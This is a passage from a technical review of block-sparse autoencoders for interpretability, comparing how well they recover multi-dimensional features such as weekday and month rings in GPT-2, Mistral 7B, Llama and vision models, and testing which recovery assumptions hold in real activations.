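Jerpelea and Ananthram examined the Grassmannian featurizer more closely on nearly the same kind of data, with 128 features in 128 dimensions and four active at a time. They used 256 blocks of three atoms and kept four blocks per activation. The featurizer's average R² was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for single atoms from an ordinary autoencoder with as many parameters. Grouping that autoencoder's atoms after training raised its score to as much as 0.65. When some features tended to occur together, the best grouping method's score fell to 0.59, while the Grassmannian featurizer's stayed at 0.77.

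The 0.77 is well below the scores that Fel and colleagues report. Part of the difference may be because Jerpelea and Ananthram mostly used one fixed configuration instead of the best of a sweep. Their more detailed results show that some features were spread over two blocks and that a few remained poorly reconstructed even with eight blocks.

Ten training runs that differed only in their random seed split different features across blocks. Line segments, spheres, helices and tori almost always fitted into one block, while the other shapes varied from run to run. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run, so neither the geometry of the data nor the design of the encoder makes it impossible to capture any feature in one block. The splits must therefore depend on the path training takes.

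Features still split when the number of blocks was changed to 128 (exactly one per feature) or 512. Keeping more blocks per activation caused more splitting, and with eight, every feature was split, because a feature can then use two blocks without displacing another feature. In a real network, the true number of active features is unknown, so an analyst could easily keep too many blocks.

The two blocks of a split feature usually cover perpendicular parts of its subspace, whereas the atoms of an ordinary autoencoder tend to cover different regions. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs of blocks through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the feature at about the third epoch (pass through the data), and their subspaces at first became more alike, then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that each block learns mainly from the activations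 it fires on, which reinforces its differences from the other. Once each block covers something the other misses, removing either would worsen the reconstruction, so gradient descent keeps both. They say they don't fully understand the process, because the two blocks would reconstruct the feature best by firing together, and the limit of four discourages that.

The proposed repair, Tournament Top-K, changes how the encoder selects blocks. It goes through the blocks from the longest code to the shortest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. Each skip counts as a win for the accepted block. Two blocks that share a feature then take turns representing it, so each has to learn the whole feature and their overlap grows. Once the overlap passes a second, higher threshold, the block with more wins excludes the other from then on whenever both are candidates.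 The tournament starts only after about 16 epochs, because many blocks that overlap early in training later settle on different features.

The share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 0.77 to 0.90 on the data with correlated features. The rule assumes that separate features overlap little, so it might suppress a real feature whose subspace lies close to another's.

Training with mixed block sizes, described earlier, also went wrong within the first few epochs, when features settled into blocks of the wrong size and stayed there. Replacing the fixed number of active blocks with a threshold and a penalty on active units did not help. As with the shuffled pairs, a better arrangement existed, but training did not reach it.

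### How far the data exceed the overlap condition

The table compares these data sets with the condition (2s − 1)μ < 1. The first limit assumes the best possible arrangement of the subspaces and comes from the trace bound, adjusted in the last row for unequal dimensions. The second uses an estimate of the largest overlap among random subspaces, the kind used in the experiments. The last column gives the width formula sb + s log(G/s) without its constant, with b = 3 for the mixed features.

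| Synthetic data | Width d | Active features | Limit, best arrangement | Limit, random subspaces | Width formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 planes | 950 | 3 | 49 | 3 | 21 |
| 1,600 circles | 200 | 16 on average | 5 | 1 | 106 |
| 128 mixed features | 128 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 26 |

For the circles, even the best arrangement of planes has an overlap of at least 0.097, so the condition can cover activations with at most five active planes. Only about one activation in 750 has five or fewer. The actual planes are random, and the closest pair probably has an overlap of about 0.4, which lowers the limit to one active plane. The guarantee doesn't cover the mixed features either. Four active features would require an overlap below 1/7 (about 0.14), but even a typical pair of random three-dimensional subspaces in 128 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.2.

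Block featurizers recovered most of the mixed features even though the overlap condition failed, so failing the condition doesn't predict that recovery will fail. In these data, close pairs are seldom active together, and interference from unrelated directions partly cancels.

The width formula matches the results better. The mixed features have about five times the width the formula gives, and the circles have only about twice. In Huang and Zhang's simulation, the group lasso recovered codes almost perfectly at about twice the formula's width, so a solver given the true planes could probably decode the circles too, but an encoder that makes a single pass needs more width.

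### Training as a separate obstacle

The overlap condition assumes a correct dictionary, so meeting it would not guarantee success either. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the dictionary and the encoder in experiments with one-dimensional features. They trained on some combinations of active features and tested on others. Sparse autoencoders did much worse than a solver given the true dictionary. The solver stayed close to perfect as the number of features grew from 50 to 10,000, and a classifier using its codes was about 97% accurate on the new combinations.

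They then kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the solver. Recovery hardly improved, because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. More data did not help the autoencoders either. In a test with 100 features, ten of them active, in 47 dimensions, they also ran a classical method that alternates between solving for codes and updating the dictionary. Its correlation with the true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. The autoencoders did not catch up at any training set size.

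The circles seem to show the opposite pattern, with atoms in the right planes but poor reconstruction, though lying in the right plane is a weaker requirement than pointing in the right direction. Barin-Pacela and colleagues require each atom to match one true direction, whereas any two independent directions in a circle's plane span it. Blocks may therefore make the dictionary easier to learn, since training has to find only the subspace, not particular axes within it. No experiment described here tests this directly.

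A better encoder is not enough at larger scales either. With 5,000 features, the classical method of Barin-Pacela and colleagues also failed to learn the dictionary, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 between its atoms and the true ones. The successful block experiments used at most 500 features, while the GPT-2 dictionary in the running example has 4,096 blocks.

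## What block-based autoencoders find in language and vision models

In synthetic experiments, researchers can compare each learned block with the true subspace it should match. Nobody knows the true dictionary for a real model, or whether one exists, so studies of these models use proxies. These measurements should improve with recovery but can also improve for other reasons.

### Proxies for recovery

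In the table, a unit is a single atom in an ordinary autoencoder or a whole block in a block-based one.

| Measure | What researchers do | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Compare rebuilt activations with the originals, or run the model on them and see how much worse it predicts the next token | Many different dictionaries can reconstruct equally well |
| Absorption | Find the units that usually signal a property, and measure how much of the signal comes from other units instead | Larger units can score better whether or not they match features |
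| Member prediction | Select units that respond to a family of words, and predict the particular word from their coefficients | The same block may also hold other families |
| AutoInterp | Have a language model describe a unit and predict from the description where it is active | A unit that is easy to describe may be only part of a feature |
| Steering | Add or remove a unit's contribution and observe the model's output | The effect may come from one direction in the block |
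| Description length | Count the bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy | An average over the dictionary says little about any one block |
| Stable rank | Divide the total variance of a block's code by the variance along its strongest direction | Several merged features can give the same value as one multi-dimensional feature |

Good reconstruction is necessary, but Fel and colleagues improved it in their vision experiments whenever they increased the block size, the number of blocks or the number of active blocks. To test how much reconstruction accuracy matters, they gradually coarsened the activations of DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until the explained variance fell to about 80%. Depth estimation needed about 90% explained variance to keep 95% of its accuracy.

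Merging is hard to detect with these measures. For example, a single block with b = d would have no absorption, because no other unit could carry the signal. Finding a shape that researchers already know from other methods, such as the weekday circle, is stronger evidence, but they know only a few such shapes.

### An early attempt on GPT-2

In *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann trained an autoencoder on layer 7 of GPT-2 with a group lasso penalty, blocks of two atoms and non-negative coefficients. At the same sparsity, it reconstructed activations slightly better than an ordinary ReLU autoencoder. In many blocks, the two atoms fired on largely the same tokens. This is weak evidence for multi-dimensional features, because duplicate atoms also fire together and the dictionary contained many of them. Some of the planes spanned by the blocks were fairly interpretable,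 but clustering the atoms of an ordinary autoencoder might well have found them too.

They then collected activations from sentences ending in the name of a month and selected the 25 atoms in each dictionary that responded most. Reconstructions from either set placed the months around a circle. The ordinary atoms mostly fired on single months, while many of the block-based atoms fired on several neighbouring months. About half of the 25 block-based atoms shared a block with another of the 25, which would almost never happen by chance in a large dictionary. But the 25 atoms were still spread over about 19 blocks, and representing the weekdays also took many blocks.

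The design partly explains this. As with the synthetic circles, non-negative coefficients favour four blocks per plane. If the months also vary in intensity, as the weekdays do, they need three dimensions, but each block has only two. Neither constraint requires 19 blocks, however.

After three months of work, Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann wrote that their results "don't seem to accomplish anything useful". They doubt the approach for more general reasons. They cannot tell whether related atoms in a block represent a multi-dimensional feature or correlated one-dimensional ones. They also suspect that a network may contain many more shapes than concepts. In the embedding layer, for example, each token has one fixed vector, so a dictionary with one atom per token reconstructs the layer perfectly with one active atom. Yet the tokens form many shapes, including a rough weekday circle, and a token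 can belong to several of them while its atom can belong to only one block.

### Matched comparisons on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi trained the SASA dictionary of the running example, with its 4,096 blocks of six, on the same layer of GPT-2. They compared it with ordinary TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. BatchTopK fixes the number of active atoms only on average over a batch. Matryoshka autoencoders use nested dictionaries of increasing size, each trained to reconstruct well on its own. All four autoencoders had 24,576 atoms and 120 active coefficients, and were trained on 300 million tokens. The training recipes differed slightly, since only SASA normalised its inputs and raised its learning rate gradually at the start.

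| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token score (higher is better) | 98.7% | 99.7% (BatchTopK) |
| First-letter absorption (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% (TopK) |
| Family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% (Matryoshka) |
| Member prediction (higher is better) | 86.2% | 68.9% (BatchTopK) |
| AutoInterp (higher is better) | 83.2% | 88.4% (Matryoshka) |

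The next-token score is 100% with the original activations and 0% when zeros replace them. SASA's shortfall is small, at 1.3%, but about four times BatchTopK's. In dictionaries half the size, SASA needed 240 active coefficients to reach 99.3%, about what the ordinary autoencoders reached with 60. Such a difference is expected if many features have fewer than six dimensions.

The family absorption test covers ten families of words, including weekdays, months, countries, colours and animals. For each family, a linear probe finds a direction in activation space that indicates membership. Absorption is high when the units that usually supply this signal supply too little of it and other units supply the rest. SASA had the lowest average absorption for all nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity that Dalili and Mahdavi tested, though in one case by only half a percentage point.

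However, the test scores whole blocks for SASA and single atoms for the other designs. A unit with six atoms can supply more of the signal than one atom, even if both dictionaries contain the same atoms. Family absorption also depended on block size. With blocks of two, it was 43.4%, close to the rate for the best ordinary autoencoder. In the smaller dictionaries with 120 active coefficients, it fell from 51.4% for blocks of two to 5.1% for blocks of eight. Larger blocks may fit the families better, or they may score better only because they contain more atoms. Scoring groups of six atoms from an ordinary autoencoder would help distinguish these explanations.

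The first-letter test avoids this problem by scoring single atoms in every design. It measures how consistently the same atoms signal the letter a word begins with. SASA did best at the setting in the table, but with 60 active coefficients BatchTopK did slightly better, scoring 9.1% against SASA's 10.7% (lower is better). With 120 active coefficients, TopK did better than SASA at both dictionary sizes. Single atoms are also a poor way to judge a block, since any rotation of the block's atoms within their subspace would span the same subspace.

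For member prediction, Dalili and Mahdavi selected the one block, or up to six ordinary atoms, that best detected a family such as the weekdays. They then trained a classifier on the coefficients to identify the member, such as which weekday a token names. A block or atom qualified only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples. This rule excludes an atom that fires only on Mondays, so if an ordinary autoencoder had a perfect atom for each weekday, none of those atoms would qualify. The test therefore shows that blocks responding to a whole family also distinguish its members, but it does not show that ordinary dictionaries lack this information.

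Raising the budget from six atoms to 24 increased SASA's accuracy to 94.8% and BatchTopK's to 86.7%, which halved the gap between them. In the smaller dictionaries with 30 active coefficients, the larger budget made no difference to any of the ordinary autoencoders, presumably because no more atoms qualified.

The lower AutoInterp score is harder to interpret. The test measures a block's activity by the length of its contribution, which leaves out the contribution's direction within the block. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one description may not cover the several related values a block can hold. Unrelated features merged into one block would also lower the score.

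They also measured the overlap between pairs of the 500 most active blocks in a smaller GPT-2 dictionary, counting only the directions that explain 90% of each block's output. The median overlap was 0.131, roughly the same as for random five-dimensional subspaces. But 0.16% of the pairs, about 200, had an overlap above 0.5. With overlap that high, the worst-case overlap condition is met only when a single block is active, and this autoencoder keeps ten active.

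### Months and weekdays in Mistral 7B

For Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA, using 4,096 blocks of eight atoms with 10 blocks active, with a published ReLU autoencoder. First-letter absorption was 25.9% for SASA and 66.1% for the ReLU autoencoder. This comparison is much less controlled, because the ReLU autoencoder had twice as many atoms and 285 active coefficients instead of 80. In GPT-2, absorption in the ordinary autoencoders rose with the number of active coefficients, so the difference in sparsity could explain part of the gap.

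They also looked for units that respond to month names but rarely to other text, and found 77 atoms in the ordinary autoencoder and eight blocks in SASA. Twelve of the atoms and two of the blocks made the largest contributions around the ring of months. The two blocks accounted for 67% of the eight blocks' activity on month names, while the twelve atoms accounted for 28% of the 77 atoms' activity. In the dominant block, the average positions of the months form a complete ring in calendar order.

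Eight blocks is much closer to compact capture than the 19 in the earlier GPT-2 experiment. However, the eight blocks contain 64 atoms, not many fewer than the 77 in the ordinary autoencoder. Blocks therefore organise the directions better but hardly reduce their number. The months also still involve more than one block.

The steering experiments used prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Dalili and Mahdavi edited the activation at the first weekday or month name and measured the total probability the model gave to all names of that kind as the next token. Removing the component in the best month block's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. For weekdays, the probability fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing the component in a random eight-dimensional subspace or in another block's subspace changed these probabilities by less than two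 percentage points.

They also replaced the name with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added the block's average contribution for month or weekday names. Adding it at twice its normal strength raised the probability of a month name from 5.6% to 78.7% and that of a weekday name from 5.0% to 80.1%. Adding vectors of the same length from other blocks or in random directions raised neither probability above 11.3%.

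The selected blocks therefore affect whether the model predicts a month or weekday, but the experiments do not test whether position on the ring affects the prediction. The added vector is a single direction averaged over all the names, and an ordinary atom that responds to any month might work equally well. A better test would move the activation within the block from one month's position to another's and check whether the predicted month changes. Dalili and Mahdavi got such changes by moving along rings in the activations, but they found those rings with principal component analysis, not with blocks.

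Removing the best block's subspace still left nearly half of the original probability. Other directions may carry the same information, or earlier layers may already have copied it to later tokens.

### One block for days, months, years and seasons

Block 1473 in the main GPT-2 dictionary responds to days, months, years and seasons. When Dalili and Mahdavi plotted its codes, the four categories occupied distinct regions. The block could represent a single feature, such as time expressions, with the particular expression as its value. Or it could contain several calendar features that training merged because the block's six dimensions had room for them.

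Under the definition of irreducibility given by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, the block holds at least two features if the weekdays lie in one subspace of it and the months in another, because the codes then form a mixture. If the categories share coordinates, such as a direction common to all dates, the codes may not separate in this way. A plot can show distinct regions in either case.

Merging seems the more likely explanation. The weekday cone needs three dimensions, and a similar shape for the months would need another three, so together they could fill the block exactly. Training also favours merging, as explained earlier. Engels and colleagues found weekdays and months in separate clusters of GPT-2 atoms. In Mistral, SASA's best blocks for months and weekdays are also different. Adding the month block's vector to weekday prompts raised the probability of month names from 0.6% to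 56.8%, but raised the probability of weekday names only from 5.0% to 8.7%.

GPT-2 could still have a shared time feature, with "date" represented in one direction and the details in others. Even then, block 1473 probably does not contain the whole feature. When Dalili and Mahdavi used an ordinary autoencoder to isolate the time-related part of GPT-2's activations, they needed ten dimensions to explain 90% of its variance.

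The months also appear in a circle within the block, but that picture comes from a linear projection fitted to the calendar order. With six coordinates and only twelve months, such a fit would explain about 55% of the variation on average even if the points were placed at random. The seasons in the picture are averages of their months, so they add no independent evidence. Applying the irreducibility test to the block's codes would be more informative, as would removing only the directions that the weekdays use and checking whether the model's predictions about months change.

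### What blocks capture in vision models

Fel and colleagues found that the Grassmannian featurizer described DINOv3 activations in the fewest bits when its blocks had two to four dimensions. Blocks of this size gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and number of active blocks they tested. The advantage was less consistent for the Vanilla featurizer, whose best block size was one, two or three depending on the setting. Fel and colleagues warn that description length changes little around the best block size and that only the general direction of the effect is reliable.

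The average stable rank levelled off at about three, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. From this, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that "most concepts in the models are multidimensional". But the number of dimensions depends heavily on the measure. The paper also reports an effective rank, based on how evenly the variance is spread, which was about ten for blocks of 16 in the Vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers. Stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions, and neither measure can distinguish one three-dimensional feature from three merged one-dimensional features.

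The strongest evidence for a recovered feature comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. Individual neurons and ordinary autoencoder atoms each respond to a narrow range of angles, but Fel and colleagues found one Grassmannian block that stays active as a curve rotates through 360 degrees.

As the curve rotates, the block's contribution traces a closed path that combines several circular motions. The main motion, which completes one turn per rotation of the curve, accounts for 59% of the variance. Motions that complete two and three turns account for 18% and 12%. To check that these faster motions were real, Fel and colleagues gave the same block an artificial input containing only the main motion and random noise. The two-turn and three-turn motions then each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance.

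Each of the three motions needs its own plane, so they take up six dimensions, like the six-dimensional closed curve described at the beginning. If each motion's variance is spread evenly over its plane, the block's stable rank is only about 3.4. An average stable rank of three therefore does not mean three-dimensional blocks would be large enough. The test varied only curves, so it cannot show whether the 16-dimensional block also holds unrelated features.

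In other studies, blocks captured features less completely. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block featurizers on DINOv3 and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that most features were split among several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on a feature.

Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, used a language model to judge whether the image regions that most activate a block share a specific meaning. A Vanilla featurizer trained on DINOv3 with object labels scored 67.9%. The score rose to 93.4% when they also initialised the blocks from the main directions of labelled objects and adjusted the loss weights during training. Initialisation may therefore matter in real models too, as it seemed to in the synthetic experiments.

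The vision results do not settle the question for language. Orientation and lighting vary continuously, so researchers can change them in small steps and check whether the block's code changes with them. The weekdays are only seven points, so they don't allow this test. Fel and colleagues suspect that applying block sparsity directly to language would assume the wrong structure, and suggest that hierarchical or temporal structure may need other designs.

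### Why the early and later results differ

The early negative result and the later positive ones come from quite different methods. Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann used blocks of two with non-negative coefficients. They also tried fixing the number of active atoms, which worked badly. SASA has larger blocks, signed coefficients, a fixed number of active blocks and a rank penalty. Fixing the number alone is unlikely to explain its better results, given the earlier failure. Block size is a more likely cause, since SASA with blocks of two had almost as much family absorption as the best ordinary autoencoder. No experiment on a language model isolates the effect of signed coefficients.

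The studies also measured success differently. Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann counted how many atoms and blocks respond to known circular features, while most of Dalili and Mahdavi's tests measure whether a block keeps information about a family together. A block can keep that information together even if it shares a feature with other blocks or holds several features at once. The two studies are most comparable on the months, where SASA comes much closer to compact capture, although it was tested in a different model and still uses at least two blocks.

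The later study uses stronger baselines than the ReLU autoencoder in the early work, including the Matryoshka design, which Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann had named as hard to beat. They had said the same of clustering, but neither study compares its blocks with clusters of ordinary atoms on these measures. Measuring family absorption and member prediction for groups like those that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama, with the same number of atoms per group, would show how much of SASA's advantage comes from training with blocks.

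## Which recovery assumptions fail in real activations

The mixed results on real models could come from imperfect training or from activations that don't fit the block-sparse model. The recovery theorems assume that subspaces overlap little, features combine freely, values fill each subspace evenly, the number and size of the blocks are known, and noise is small. Real activations seem to violate all of these assumptions to some degree. But a violation doesn't always prevent recovery. In the synthetic experiments, block featurizers recovered most features even though the subspaces overlapped far too much for the theorem to apply.

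### Related concepts share directions

The overlap condition, (2s − 1)μ < 1, holds for two active blocks only if every pair of subspaces has an overlap below 1/3. Related concepts can easily overlap more than that. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of single atoms on CLIP, using a solver in place of the encoder. A ReLU autoencoder had one atom for beer bottles, while their dictionary had five related atoms for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The five have pairwise cosines of about 0.5 and often fire on the same images. With an overlap of 0.5, the condition holds only when a single atom is active.

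A solver could still distinguish five directions with pairwise cosines of 0.5, because they are linearly independent and fitting them together by least squares magnifies noise by a factor of at most 1.41. At cosines of 0.9, the factor would be 3.2. Overlap at the 0.5 level therefore removes the guarantee but doesn't prevent recovery. An encoder that scores atoms by projection is more prone to error, because each active atom gives the other four scores half as high as its own, and these may exceed the scores of weak active features outside the group.

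Trained dictionaries can make features look better separated than they are. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) plots the cosines between all pairs of atoms in dictionaries trained on vision models. The cosines cluster tightly around zero in ordinary sparse autoencoders, but spread much more widely in a design that picks atoms one at a time, as matching pursuit does. The atoms in ordinary sparse autoencoders must therefore be nearly perpendicular partly because of the training method, so their angles are weak evidence about the network's own features.

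*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports more favourable results. It finds that, in a trained dictionary, the largest cosine μ between two atoms is below 1 and the number of active atoms is below c/μ. But the first condition rules out only parallel atoms, and the second depends on a constant c that the theory does not specify.

Nelson and colleagues made a more informative measurement on dictionaries with 40 active atoms. For each activation, they took the 80 atoms with the largest coefficients before selection and computed the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S, where D_S contains those atoms. If the atoms were perpendicular, every eigenvalue would be 1. The average squared deviation from 1 was 0.183 for a TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M and 0.163 on the vision model DINOv2. Random directions would give about 0.10, so the atoms with the largest coefficients for the same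 activation are somewhat more aligned than random ones.

The Pythia figure corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.43. The largest deviation must be at least that large, so it exceeds the 0.414 that Eldar and Mishali's recovery theorem allows. Penalizing the quantity measured for Pythia lowered it from 0.183 to 0.114 in an autoencoder with signed coefficients. With the penalty, a solver's choices of active atoms overlapped more between training runs (47% instead of 40%), but the encoder's choices overlapped less (53% instead of 63%). Better-separated atoms therefore help a solver but don't necessarily help a one-pass encoder.

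### Features that come in fixed combinations

Kong and Lucey's uniqueness theorem requires every set of s blocks to occur, and Bajwa and colleagues assume that all such sets are equally likely. Language satisfies neither assumption. In one dictionary of 131,072 atoms, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one feature is a special case of the other, such as jazz within music and John Coltrane within jazz. That is nearly one pair per atom, though a tiny share of the 8.6 billion possible pairs.

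When one feature is nested within another, the sparsity penalty can favor a dictionary that hides the broader feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case with two perpendicular directions, where feature 2 occurs only together with feature 1. Suppose each feature contributes a vector of length 1. With one atom for each feature, the L1 penalty is 2λ when both are present. If the second atom instead points along the sum of the two directions, it alone can reconstruct the pair, with a penalty of 1.41λ. The first atom then does not fire when feature 2 is present, although the reconstruction is still perfect. The tests on GPT-2 were meant to measure this effect, called absorption. In Gemma 2 2B, an atom for words beginning with S did not fire on "short" because an atom for that word fired instead.

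Blocks don't remove this incentive, because the group lasso penalty falls by the same amount when one block contains the sum.

Weaker correlations prevent recovery mainly when the dictionary is too small. *Feature Hedging* (2025) tests a case in which a second feature occurs 20% of the time when the first is present and 10% of the time when it isn't. An autoencoder too narrow to hold both features mixed them in one atom when the sparsity penalty was weak, but not when it was strong. An autoencoder with enough atoms for both learned the true features. Nobody knows how large the dictionary for a real network needs to be.

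Peng and colleagues also prove that, for nested families of one broad feature and two narrower ones, a large enough dictionary identifies when each feature is active. The narrower features' directions remain ambiguous for the reason given earlier. In tests on word prefixes, places and species, the two largest dictionaries had the best average recovery at every level of the hierarchy.

Real features also differ greatly in how often they occur, whereas Theodosis and colleagues' proof about training assumes equal frequencies. Choi and colleagues tested existing autoencoders on synthetic activations of width 768 with an average of 60 active atoms. They varied the number of atoms from 3,072 to 12,288, and made the atoms' frequencies range from equal to inversely proportional to rank. The autoencoders generally did worse as the dictionary grew and the frequencies became less equal. Even with equal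 frequencies, the average cosine between TopK's atoms and the true ones fell from 0.98 in the smallest dictionary to 0.18 in the largest.

The solver-based method recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings, so the features were recoverable and the ordinary autoencoders failed because of how they were trained. But the experiment didn't test correlated features, because each atom fired independently of the others.

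### Weekdays lie on seven spokes

Dalili and Mahdavi's proof that one block is optimal for a feature assumes that the feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere. Gupta and colleagues tested a weaker condition, whether the weekdays form a continuous ring. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and mainly reported the Llama results.

They averaged the activations for each weekday over many template sentences and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved activations along this curve at layer 2 and measured the effect on layer 28 and on the model's predictions. The output changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between, whereas one would expect equal steps to have similar effects if the ring represented a continuous quantity.

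In Llama, small movements along the ring had 3.7 times as large an effect between weekdays as at the weekdays themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. For small changes in all directions taken together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, respectively. The evidence for separate states therefore comes mainly from movement along the ring, and is weak in GPT-2 XL. Moving the activation at layer 28 instead gave a smooth response, which may explain why earlier work found a continuous ring.

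Gupta and colleagues also looked for something that might fill the gaps between weekdays, such as the time of day. In sentences that named a clock time and a weekday, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, the time shifted a point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a point halfway towards the next weekday changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large movement in the direction that separates late from early changed it by more than an hour.

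Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two weekdays, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't produce activations in the gaps between days on the ring either. Their activations stayed near the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring as the sentence favoured the two days more equally, so the activations lie along seven spokes.

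For the last test, on natural text, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web page excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday. They fitted the weekday plane to a third of the excerpts and examined the rest. Points for the same weekday typically scattered by 0.65 ring radii. Neighbouring weekdays were only 0.90 radii apart, so the days overlapped and filled much of the plane. They then replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and seven clear clusters appeared.

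Context shifting all seven weekdays together accounted for about 87% of the original scatter, measured by squared distance. A filled plane in natural text therefore doesn't show that a feature takes continuous values. The shift is also a form of interference, typically about 0.6 times the ring's radius. If the context's effects pointed in random directions, they would have to be about 27 times as long as the radius to cause a shift this large. Comparing their actual length with this figure would show whether context overlaps the weekday plane more than chance would predict.

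The seven spokes still span the plane, but representing the data no longer requires a single block. If the remaining scatter is equal in both directions, seven atoms with one active at a time would capture about 97% of the variance in the plane. The group lasso penalty is the same whether each weekday has its own block or one block spans the plane.

SASA's rank penalty favours a single block for the weekdays. If the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced on a unit circle, they have the same variance in every direction as the full circle. With λ = 0.1, one block therefore again has a total loss of 0.19, compared with 0.58 for seven blocks. Every other way of dividing the days among blocks also has a higher loss than one block. The assumption that a feature is spread evenly over a sphere is therefore stricter than necessary here.

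Even when a block recovers the plane, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday may not represent anything in the model. This may not hold for concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, and Gupta and colleagues leave those to future work.

### No fixed list of blocks

The uniqueness theorems assume a fixed number of blocks of a known size. Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann suspect that the embedding layer has more multi-dimensional shapes than tokens. If so, the data cannot determine all the shapes, by the earlier count of unknowns.

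In the embedding layer, the number of distinct activations n cannot exceed the vocabulary size. With s = 20 and b = 6, GPT-2's 50,257 tokens allow at most about 7,100 blocks. With more blocks, many dictionaries would generally fit the embeddings equally well, so recovery would fail. In later layers, activations also depend on the context, so more text provides more distinct activations and this limit disappears.

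*Negative Results on Group SAEs* points out that a feature may also belong to several groups. The block-sparse model can represent this, since a token such as "Monday" can activate several blocks at once. But if those blocks always activate together, the data may not determine which coordinates belong to which block, as with the two circles described earlier.

The block sizes are unknown too, and most features may need only one dimension. Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann tried to learn the groups in a small synthetic experiment. They gave each feature a position in a plane, then pulled features that occurred together towards each other and pushed the others apart. This worked when different groups never occurred together. When each pair occurred independently with probability 0.1, the method still found the pairs, but chance co-occurrences also pulled unrelated pairs towards each other.

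Some directions may not have a fixed meaning. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of atoms in Gemma 2 2B that point in nearly opposite directions. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Pushing the activation towards one of the atoms often made the model continue with the topic that the atom was associated with in that text.

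A language model then judged which atom each continuation matched. For the pairs that responded best, it judged 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when comparing them with examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% unclear with examples from other texts. These atoms may represent whatever topic is current, in which case a dictionary could recover the direction correctly even though no single description of it would hold across texts. They could also represent a general property that is hard to name.

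### Dense features and unexplained error

The block-sparse model assumes that each activation is a sum of a few features plus a little noise. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) reported early evidence for this in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. The token embeddings of several language models were much sparser than random Gaussian data. In four small BERT models, all layers were sparse, though the middle layers were the least sparse. On synthetic data, their measure tracked the true number of active features only up to about 20, so it could miss many weaker features.

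Some features are active much of the time. Sun and colleagues call an atom dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. To find out whether training creates such atoms, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense atoms from activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder. It learned almost no dense atoms. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense atoms did not have this effect, so the density comes from the activations themselves. Some dense atoms track position in a sentence or paragraph, and others track parts of speech. Many form opposite pairs like those described above.

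A feature that never switched off would make every other block's subspace ambiguous, because each could be tilted towards it as described earlier. Most of the dense atoms discussed here fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, so each is off on plenty of tokens that can resolve this ambiguity. An analyst could also remove the dense subspace first and look for sparse blocks in the remaining dimensions.

The error that autoencoders leave is much larger than the theorems allow. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues report a fitted formula for the share of variance that a dictionary of M atoms leaves unexplained:

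0.186 + 2.708 M^(−0.317)

This gives an error of 31% for 16,384 atoms and 22% for a million. The floor of about 19% is an extrapolation, so it doesn't prove that the remaining error is irreducible. One possible cause is that part of the activation has no sparse structure. In another study, larger dictionaries hardly reduced the error on Gaussian data.

An error with 19% of the activation's squared length is 44% as long as the activation. With δ_2s = 0.2, Eldar and Mishali's bound would then allow errors in the code up to 3.7 times as long as the activation, which is too large to be useful. Random noise of the same size would do much less harm. If it were spread evenly over the 768 dimensions of the GPT-2 example, it would add at most about 10% of the activation's length to any of the 4,096 blocks, compared with about 20% for each of 20 equal, perpendicular contributions.

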